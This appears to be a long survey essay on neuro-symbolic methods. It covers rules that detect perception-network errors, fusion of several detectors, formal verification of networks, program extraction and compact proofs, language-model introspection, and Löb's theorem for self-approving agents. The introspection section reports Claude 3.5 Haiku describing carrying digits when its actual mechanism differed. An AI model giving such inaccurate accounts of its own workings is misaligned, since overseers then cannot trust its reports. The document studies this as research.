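No program can check the statement "this is a cup" as conclusively as Lean can check a proof. A simulator can check whether an apple is in the fridge because it stores the apple's position. In a real kitchen, the check needs another image and usually another network, which may make the same mistake. People also disagree about whether a measuring jug or a broken mug counts as a cup, so there is no exact definition to check against. A solver can reject contradictory facts, such as one cup in two places, but it can miss reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns wrong concepts that still satisfy every rule.

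Lean's users can also build on a huge library of definitions. For other tasks, symbolic knowledge is often incomplete or missing, as Dhayalkar notes in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. This can be a problem even when perception is easy. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave coloured-grid puzzles to a solver that represents objects with hand-designed symbols. It solved 94.5% of a simple set but only 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle has its own rule. General models have since done far better, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% on the benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

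A robot can also invent symbols. In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026), a robot learns codes for objects and actions from what happens when it moves things. Its action codes have five bits, which allows 32 actions. Four bits gave too few choices for accurate planning. The codes suit the robot's pushing and stacking tasks, but they have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means.

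A planner treats the facts it receives as true. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a planner for a two-armed robot did better, by an average of 17.5%, than a vision-language model that wrote its own plans. But in some of the planner's failures, the vision-language model that supplied its facts had labelled an apple as a tomato. In others, the plan was valid but had the wrong goal, such as moving an object to the plate instead of the cutting board.

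One remedy is for the robot to look again when the network's confidence is low. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) reports that this raised success by 10%. But the robot will not look again if the network mislabels an apple as a tomato with a high score, such as 0.95.

### Symbols on demand

Supporters of these hybrids can reply that missing symbols are no longer a serious problem, because vision-language models can recognise almost anything that has a name. ViperGPT's `find` already accepted any short noun phrase in 2023. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes a planner that gets its symbols from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. The planner far outperformed direct use of a vision-language model on block-stacking puzzles, Towers of Hanoi and simulated kitchen tasks. The household agent's results also support the reply, since the agent had no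 special training in either simulator.

These successes involve everyday objects or coloured blocks, which are common in the models' training data. Concept-RuleNet's model could supply plenty of words for blood cells, which have a specialised vocabulary, but still misclassified four cells in five. The missed fork is a different sort of failure, because "fork" was an available symbol but the model did not apply it to the object on the table.

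A new symbol also needs rules before a planner can use it. A vision-language model may recognise that a plate is cracked, but the planner will treat it like any other plate until somebody adds a rule against putting cracked plates in the dishwasher. The Hanoi hybrid learned its rules from demonstrations, which is encouraging, but those involved only a few blocks and platforms.

Symbols could also come from inside the network that controls the robot. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the hidden layers of OpenVLA, another open VLA, for signals that correspond to object properties, relations between objects and the state of the current action. A symbolic program could use such signals to monitor the robot, provided that each signal tracks what its label describes.

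## Rules that detect a perception model's errors, 2023 to 2026

Error detection and correction rules (EDCR) are the most developed way to monitor a network without reading its hidden layers. They let a program learn from past mistakes when to doubt the network's answers. The computer scientist Paulo Shakarian and colleagues have worked on them since 2023. The logical part of such a system reasons about the network as well as the scene, using statements such as "the network labelled this object a pedestrian" and "that label is wrong".

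A detection rule covers one label. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, write it in roughly this form:

error_α(X) ← pred_α(X) ∧ (cond₁(X) ∨ cond₂(X) ∨ …)

If the network gives an input the label α and at least one of the rule's conditions holds, the program treats the label as an error. A condition can be anything a program can test that might accompany mistakes. Some conditions come from knowledge of the subject, such as a top speed for walkers. Others use conflicting output from a second network, or the first network's own output, as when it labels a car both "Toyota" and "American". A correction rule also supplies a new label, such as "Dodge" for that car.

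People choose the candidate conditions, and a program selects from them using examples with known answers. Xi, Scaria and colleagues described the first such program in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023). For each label, the program starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that catches the most errors. It stops when any further condition would discard too many correct labels. A setting called ε limits how far recall can fall, where recall is the share of a class's real members that the network labels correctly.

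### What a rule gains and loses

Suppose the scenes contain 100 pedestrians, and the delivery vehicle's network labels 100 objects "pedestrian", 80 of them correctly. A rule flags the label as a possible error if the object is moving faster than 4 metres per second. It flags 20 objects, of which 8 are people running and 12 are something else, mostly cyclists. The table shows the effect of discarding those 20 labels.

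| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" labels | 100 | 80 |
| Correct labels | 80 | 72 |
| Precision (share of labels that are correct) | 80% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rule improves precision without changing the F1 score. Discarding the labels makes sense only if a false "pedestrian" label is worse than a missed pedestrian, but for a vehicle that must stop for pedestrians, missing one is worse. Slowing down and looking again would be safer. With ε set at 0.05, the learning program would reject this condition because recall falls by 0.08.

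Shakarian and colleagues proved an exact formula for the change in precision:

change = (share flagged ÷ share not flagged) × (error rate among flagged labels − error rate among all labels)

In the example, precision rises by (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10. Precision rises if and only if the flagged labels are wrong more often than the network's "pedestrian" labels in general, since removing a worse-than-average batch raises the average of the rest. The proof does not assume that conditions and errors are independent, and a learning program can use the formula to guide its search. Discarding labels can never increase recall, and a second formula gives the amount lost.

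They also proved that relabelling can raise a class's precision only if the objects added to the class belong there more often than those already in it. Suppose the program relabels all 20 flagged objects as cyclists, and 9 of them are. It fixes 9 labels and spoils 8, so the total number of correct labels rises by one. But if the network had already labelled 100 other objects "cyclist" and was right about 70, the precision of that label falls from 70% to 79/120, or 66%. A program may therefore detect that a label is probably wrong without having a good replacement.

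A useful condition also can't be more common among all of the network's "pedestrian" labels than among the wrong ones. In the example, it applies to 20% of all "pedestrian" labels and 60% of the wrong ones.

These results don't guarantee that a rule will keep working somewhere new. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if it detects errors in every environment in a given set, and they argue that contradictory labels clearly qualify. That seems too strong, because a contradiction shows that at least one label is wrong but not which one. If fog made the network mistake Japanese cars for American ones, the rule about Toyotas would discard correct labels.

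### Journeys, vehicles and metal prices

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on GPS records of journeys, which a network classified as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. The rules checked for implausible speeds and used the outputs of extra networks, each trained to recognise one mode of travel. The rules caught 78% of the errors made by the best earlier network, and 99.6% of the labels they flagged were wrong.

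Correction was much less successful, raising that network's accuracy only from 74.7% to 76.0%. If the detection figures apply to the same test, replacing each flagged label with a random choice from the other four modes would have added about five percentage points. The learning program is stricter, rejecting any relabelling that would be right less often than the existing labels of the new class.

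The rules were more useful when the journeys included modes of travel that the networks had not seen in training. Xi and colleagues trained networks without any examples of walking or driving, then gave the rule-learning program a fifth of the missing examples. Accuracy rose by 17% to 18%, reaching 0.65, without any change to the networks.

*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to images. The networks gave each image a specific label, such as "T-72", and a general one, such as "tank". The rules' conditions were the network's other label and the outputs of additional networks. A new learning program maximised the F1 score for detecting errors. The table compares this score (%) with those of two alternatives.

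| Images | Neural network trained to detect errors | Rules, earlier program | Rules, new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 69.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| OpenImage, 36 classes | 63.7 | 46.5 | 65.8 |

The rules did slightly better than an opaque error detector and were also readable. On the military vehicles, the network's two labels contradicted each other in only 126 of 1,621 test images, while the specific label was wrong in about 740. The rules must therefore have detected most of the errors they found through disagreement with the additional networks.

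The learned rules also recovered most of the hierarchy (for example, that a T-72 is a tank), which the program had not been given. Kricheli and colleagues then used these constraints to retrain the network with Logic Tensor Networks. Accuracy on specific labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4% for military vehicles, but by only 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points on the other two sets.

Correction is easier with only two classes, because rejecting one label leaves only the other. In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a metal's price would move more than two standard deviations from its 20-day average. A typical rule changes the main network's "no spike" to "spike" if another specified network predicts a spike. For cobalt, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.85 while precision fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The best F1 score rose from 0.73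 to 0.83 for cobalt, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 for copper. Lee and colleagues compared the rules with single networks, not with a simple vote among the same networks, so the gain may come from combining several predictions rather than from logic.

### Reconciling six detectors

Discarding doubtful labels lowers recall, but another model may have labelled the same object correctly. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025, for the 2026 AAAI conference) combines several models by abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the assumptions that best account for them. An example of an assumption is "trust detector A when it reports a vehicle". After the error rules have removed suspect labels, a program searches for the set of assumptions that keeps the most labels while limiting the number of objects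 with conflicting labels.

Suppose that no conflicts are allowed and two detectors report the following:

| Object | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Nothing | Vehicle |

The program rejects A's "pedestrian" labels because that leaves all three objects with a label, whereas rejecting B's "vehicle" labels would leave object 3 without one. Object 1 therefore becomes a vehicle. The choice depends on object 3, not on any further evidence about object 1. It is reasonable if the detectors are usually right, but it can't establish which detector is right about object 1.

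The experiment used simulated aerial pictures of a city and six detectors, each trained on one kind of weather. Each of the 15 test sets mixed several kinds of weather. An exact optimiser achieved an average F1 score of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best single detector on each set. Leiva and colleagues report average relative improvements of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. A faster approximate search averaged 0.43. Majority voting scored 0.20, which is suspiciously low because the detectors averaged 0.35 individually.

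A follow-up study, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the voting method was a weak one. It tested several kinds of vote with newer detectors. When only the detectors that found the object voted, the average was 0.64, against 0.63 for the exact abductive method. When a missed object also counted as a vote, the average fell to 0.46.

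Abduction did have an advantage in one test, where a simulated attacker made three of the six detectors give the same wrong label to 90% of the objects. The abductive method averaged 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the best voting method.

Both studies also relied on information that would be unavailable in a new environment. The researchers used the true positions of objects to decide which detections referred to the same object. In the follow-up, they also removed detections that matched no real object before comparing the methods.

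### Equations from a language model

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) uses detection rules to decide when Phi-3, a small language model, needs help from GPT-4o, a more expensive one. Phi-3 translates a word problem into equations ten times. The rules' conditions measure how complicated the equations are and how much the ten answers differ. If a rule applies, GPT-4o receives the problem, the equations and a description of the suspected fault, and writes new equations. The program SymPy then solves them.

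| Method | DRAW-1K (algebra problems) | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one attempt | 75.2% | 52.2% |
| Phi-3, vote among its solvable answers | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Phi-3, with GPT-4o when a rule applies | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The rules sent 36% of the algebra problems (DRAW-1K) and 43% of the arithmetic problems (GSM8K) to GPT-4o. This avoided more than half the calls but clearly lowered accuracy. Sending the same shares at random, and using the vote for the rest, would give accuracies of about 85.4% and 71.5%. By that comparison, the rules worked well on GSM8K but hardly better than chance on DRAW-1K.

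A separate error detector may still be useful. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) suggests that a language model's skill at solving problems is only weakly related to its skill at locating mistakes in a student's solution. But Yang and colleagues' rules do not locate mistakes either. When the model produces many equations, one rule triggers a prompt to use fewer. Long systems of equations are often wrong because the problems are hard, so this prompt treats a sign of difficulty as the mistake. Even so, prompts based on the rules worked better than a fixed prompt.

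### Metacognition without a view inside

*Metacognitive AI* (2024), which Shakarian co-wrote, presents this work as part of a wider programme. It argues for using symbolic methods in metacognition because symbolic knowledge and perception models can detect and correct each other's errors, and because a symbolic language can be used to describe explicitly when a perception model fails. By this account, a system that uses logic only in its training loss is not metacognitive, because the logic never identifies an error for the system to act on.

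The word fits these rules if it means self-monitoring. A person can usefully learn that they misjudge distances at night without knowing how their vision works. The rules also respond to real mistakes, unlike the 2017 colour agent's belief that it was infallible.

Shakarian and colleagues define metacognition as reasoning about an agent's "own internal processes", but their framework doesn't assume access to a network's weights. When the conditions depend only on outputs and context, two networks that give the same outputs will get the same rules, however different their weights are. The rule about fast-moving pedestrians predicts that the network will mislabel cyclists, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on legs, upright posture or something in the background. An engineer would want to know that before trying to repair the network.

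The 2026 study by Leiva and colleagues uses a detector's internal activations. For each of four labels, its program groups the detector's activations on training images into three clusters and records the centre of each. It then measures how far a new object's activations are from all 12 centres, and a set of decision trees converts those distances into a probability of error. If that probability is too high, the rule flags the object's label as doubtful.

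This removes the need for hand-written conditions, but the error detector found only 19% of the errors on average, and 74% of its warnings were correct. It flagged almost entirely different labels from an older set of rules based on object sizes and street maps, with only 4.7% of all flagged labels in common on one test set. Yet the final F1 scores differed by less than 0.002, which suggests neither set of rules had much effect once the program had combined six detectors.

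The rule is also harder to interpret than one about speed, because its condition is the output of another learned model. A large distance from a cluster's centre is not tied to any stated feature of the scene, such as legs, wheels or fog. Finding what it corresponds to would require analysing the activations.

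## Deductive analysis of a network's internals, 2017 to 2026

A network computes its activations from its input and weights by fixed arithmetic. Once a program has written that arithmetic as constraints, a solver can reason about it exactly. Whether the result counts as an interpretation depends on what the solver has to prove and on who chooses the terms used to describe it.

### A network written as constraints

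Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)

Suppose an engineer wants a proof that y is never negative when a ≥ b. With p and q as the outputs of the two ReLUs, the solver receives these constraints:

- a ≥ b
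- Either a − b ≥ 0 and p = a − b, or a − b < 0 and p = 0.
- Either b − a ≥ 0 and q = b − a, or b − a < 0 and q = 0.
- y = p − q
- y < 0, which denies the claim

Each ReLU is either on (its input is at least 0) or off, so there are four cases:

1. If both are on, a equals b, so y = 0.
2. If only the first is on, y = a − b, which is positive.
3. If only the second is on, a is less than b, which contradicts the first constraint.
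4. If both are off, a is less than b and b is less than a, which is impossible.

No case satisfies all the constraints, so the claim is true. Without the first constraint, the solver would find a counterexample such as a = 0 and b = 1, which gives y = −1.

A person might notice that this network simply calculates a − b. That is the best explanation of what the network does, but it does not appear in the solver's proof.

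Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. It temporarily lets the input and output of a ReLU violate the ReLU function, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to.

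Specialised tools before Reluplex had handled networks with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### From 300 units to 138 million weights

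Most leading verifiers now begin by calculating the range of values each unit can take. If a is between 2 and 3 and b is between 0 and 1, then a − b is between 1 and 3, so the first ReLU is always on, the second is always off, and the verifier has only one case to check. If both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, the ranges don't determine which ReLU is on, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

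Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on the main track's 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
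| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, but their attention layers use more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs. That benchmark's organisers had also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the tool's success rate on ordinary images should be higher than 61.5%.

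Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, but this result may be unreliable. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark contains few if any false properties, so it can't reveal whether a verifier wrongly reports properties as proved.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most of these tools provide no similar way to check a claim that none exists. Even α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each claim that no counterexample exists, which would give network verification something like Lean's kernel. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results, so an output very close to the limit can be on one side of it in the proof and on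 the other when the network runs.

Most questions about image classifiers are about whether a small change to the pixels could change the label. A proof that it can't is useful, but it doesn't establish that the label names the right concept or show what the units between the pixels and the label respond to.

One set of verification questions uses a generator network to partly avoid the lack of a formal definition for something visible. The generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. But each proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, and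 it depends on the generator placing the vehicle at the right distance.

### Programs from hidden states

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover the algorithm a network had learned. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. Such a network passes a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS has five steps:

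1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest one with perfect test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives nearly the same outputs.
3. It runs the network on many examples and sorts the hidden states into clusters. If the clusters could stand for bits or for points on a grid of whole numbers, it labels them that way.
4. It makes a table showing how each label and input lead to the next label and to the output, then searches for the simplest formulas that fit.
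5. It writes the formulas as a Python program.

In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits are enough to label. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters, and kept the one that gave the shortest program. In that program, a and b are the two bits, and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, read from right to left. At each step, the new a, which is also the output, is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and the new b is 1 if at least two of them are.

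This is column addition as taught in school, with b as the carried digit. For 3 + 1 (11 + 01 in binary), the program outputs 0, 0 and 1 from right to left, giving 100, which is 4. Nobody had built carrying into MIPS, but a person who reads the formulas can recognise it.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, wrote correct programs for 30 after seeing examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark excluded any task that the recurrent networks had not learned perfectly, so MIPS's score measures only how often it could extract an algorithm from a network known to contain one.

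The simplification in step 2 made the extracted programs much easier to read. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without that step, the program extracted from it was already explicit and symbolic, but it had five interlinked variables and constants such as 198 and 483, and would not help most readers. With the step, the program simply stored the last five numbers and added them, which most readers would find helpful.

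Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity instead of bits or whole numbers. The amount of computation is also a problem, because trying every assignment takes 24 attempts for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

Michaud and colleagues proved by hand, in the verification language Dafny, that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network, which had only passed tests, so small errors in its hidden state might still build up when it adds very long numbers.

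Later work has extended program extraction to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a trained transformer in RASP, a small programming language for the operations transformers can perform. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the method then intervenes on parts of the program to find a small piece that is enough to perform the task. The resulting program is often short and readable, but the transformers were small and had learned algorithmic puzzles and formal languages.

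### Proofs built on an explanation

An explanation of a network can also shorten a proof about it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, based on the dimensions given in the paper.

The first step was to work out how the networks did the task. Attention is divided among the four numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. The network then copies whatever it attends to. If the list contains 62 once and 61 three times, 62 gets about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention. Its share would be larger if the gap between the two values were wider.

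The next step was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is the result of that calculation on a particular network's weights. The table shows the average proven minimum for the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
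|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The cubic proof checks only lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. To cover the list 10, 20, 62, 30, it checks lists such as 10, 10, 62, 30 and 20, 20, 62, 30. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 10s and 20s can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. This makes the calculation about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

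The sub-cubic proofs also group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts it, where y is between 0 and 10. The total effect is always 0, but a proof that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the score falls by no more than 10. Gross and colleagues reduced such errors by moving the shared part of one term into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee was only 34.9%.

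The same problem limits the method on larger networks. An explanation always leaves out small effects that look like noise, and unless somebody knows how they combine, the proof has to assume the worst case. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 1 typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the proof's guarantee became useless, although the actual errors were small.

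The results still give a way to measure how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason. An accurate and simple explanation should lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. By that standard, the account of attention and copying is decent but clearly incomplete, because it explains about 70 of the 99.92 percentage points.

Researchers later applied compact proofs to transformers that had learned modular addition (like addition on a clock face) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the original network's activations as combinations of features. It leaves constructing a full formal proof to future work.

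Other recent methods use a solver to check an explanation directly. They usually concern a circuit, the part of a network that produces one behaviour. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes checking whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program for every input in a stated set. If it doesn't, the solver can return an input on which they differ. This comes close to what a reasoner would need, because the solver would be testing a readable statement about the network's mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses network verification to find circuits that provably agree with the whole model over a continuous range of inputs.

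All of this work remains small in scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves for inputs near a given one, and one of its case studies uses a synthetic model with 1,218 parameters. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certifying a transformer one block at a time and then combining the certificates, partly because existing verification tools often can't handle modern language models.

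### What language models report about themselves

A much easier way to get a description of a language model's internal states is to ask the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the answers are related to those states. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

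Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the best layer and strength. It almost never claimed to notice anything when Lindsey had added nothing. In the successful trials, the model mentioned an injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. But a method that misses four in five cases is unreliable, and the researchers chose the concepts and inserted them artificially.

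A model's explanation of how it does something can be wrong. Earlier in 2025, Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is not the mechanism the researchers found. Michaud and colleagues' recurrent network did carry, though it could not report doing so.

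In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald also found little sign of introspection when they asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words. A model's answers did not match its own internal probabilities any better than they matched those of a very similar model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on "verbalizable" representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Self-reports can't cover other states, but a solver can take any weight or activation as a variable.

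### Four conditions for a useful analysis

A logical reasoner is suited to interpreting a network if it has access to the network's internals, its symbols correspond to those internals, the deduction is computationally feasible, and a reader can follow the result. None of the logical methods above fully meets all four conditions for a realistic vision network.

| Method | Access | Fitting symbols | Affordable deduction | Readable result |
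|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN | Yes | For inputs and outputs only | Often, for narrow questions | The verdict, but not the reasons |
| Program extraction | Yes | Bits and whole numbers | For tiny networks | Yes, if simplification works |
| Compact proofs | Yes | Size, attention and copying | For very small transformers | Yes, but with a weaker guarantee |

Access is the easiest condition to meet, since anyone who runs a network can read its weights. The computation required is a serious problem, but the progress in nine years from analyzing networks with 300 ReLUs to analyzing VGG16 suggests that it will keep shrinking for some kinds of question.

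Finding the right symbols looks harder. Program extraction and compact proofs have worked on tasks whose concepts, such as a carried digit or the larger of two numbers, can be defined exactly. Legs and pedestrians have no exact definition in terms of pixels, so a solver can't prove that a group of activations represents either.

The last two conditions also conflict. The brute-force proof about the largest of four numbers gives the strongest guarantee but explains nothing, like the unread Riemann proof. Shorter proofs explain more but give weaker guarantees, at least until someone understands the remaining noise.

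In all the studies of verification, program extraction and compact proofs described here, researchers or their tools analysed a separate trained network. A model described itself only in the introspection experiments, where it had no logic engine and researchers altered its activations and judged its answers. The Apperception Engine, with its binary network, comes closest to combining self-description with a logic engine, although its theories were about its input.

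A system could in principle run a verifier on its own weights. The delivery vehicle's program could check whether any tiny change to the current image would switch its label from "pedestrian" to "traffic cone", and slow down if so. This would give an error detection rule a condition that depends on the weights. The main difficulty would be speed, since the competition allowed 100 seconds for each question about the small vision transformers.

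### What Löb's theorem forbids

People sometimes suspect that logic rules out this kind of self-analysis. The relevant theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any formal system T that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express "T proves P" as a statement about numbers, because proofs can be encoded as numbers. To show that its proofs are generally trustworthy, T would have to prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P.

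Löb's theorem says that T can prove this for a particular P only if it can already prove P. The argument is short:

1. Construct a statement S that says "if T proves S, then P".
2. Suppose T proves S. Then T can also prove that it proves S. Putting the two together, T proves P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. Now assume that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 3, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is exactly what S says. T has therefore proved S.
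5. By step 2, T proves P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. A stronger system can prove this about a weaker one, as with the Lean checkers whose proofs of correctness assume that set theory is sound, but then somebody has to trust the stronger system.

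The theorem doesn't prevent a prover from analysing a perception network. The statement "y is not negative when a ≥ b" is about subtraction and two ReLUs, not about what the prover can prove. A real network has more units, but it still has finitely many weights and possible digital images, so a program could in principle settle any question about its outputs by trying every image. The obstacle is the time this would take, which is the same whether or not the network is part of the prover's own system.

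Löb's theorem matters more if a system replaces its prover. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty for an agent that builds a successor and tries to approve in advance any action the successor will take on the basis of a proof. If the successor uses the same logic, the agent would have to trust its own proofs in general, which the theorem rules out. Replacing the perception network does not raise this problem, because the prover can analyse the new weights as it did the old ones.
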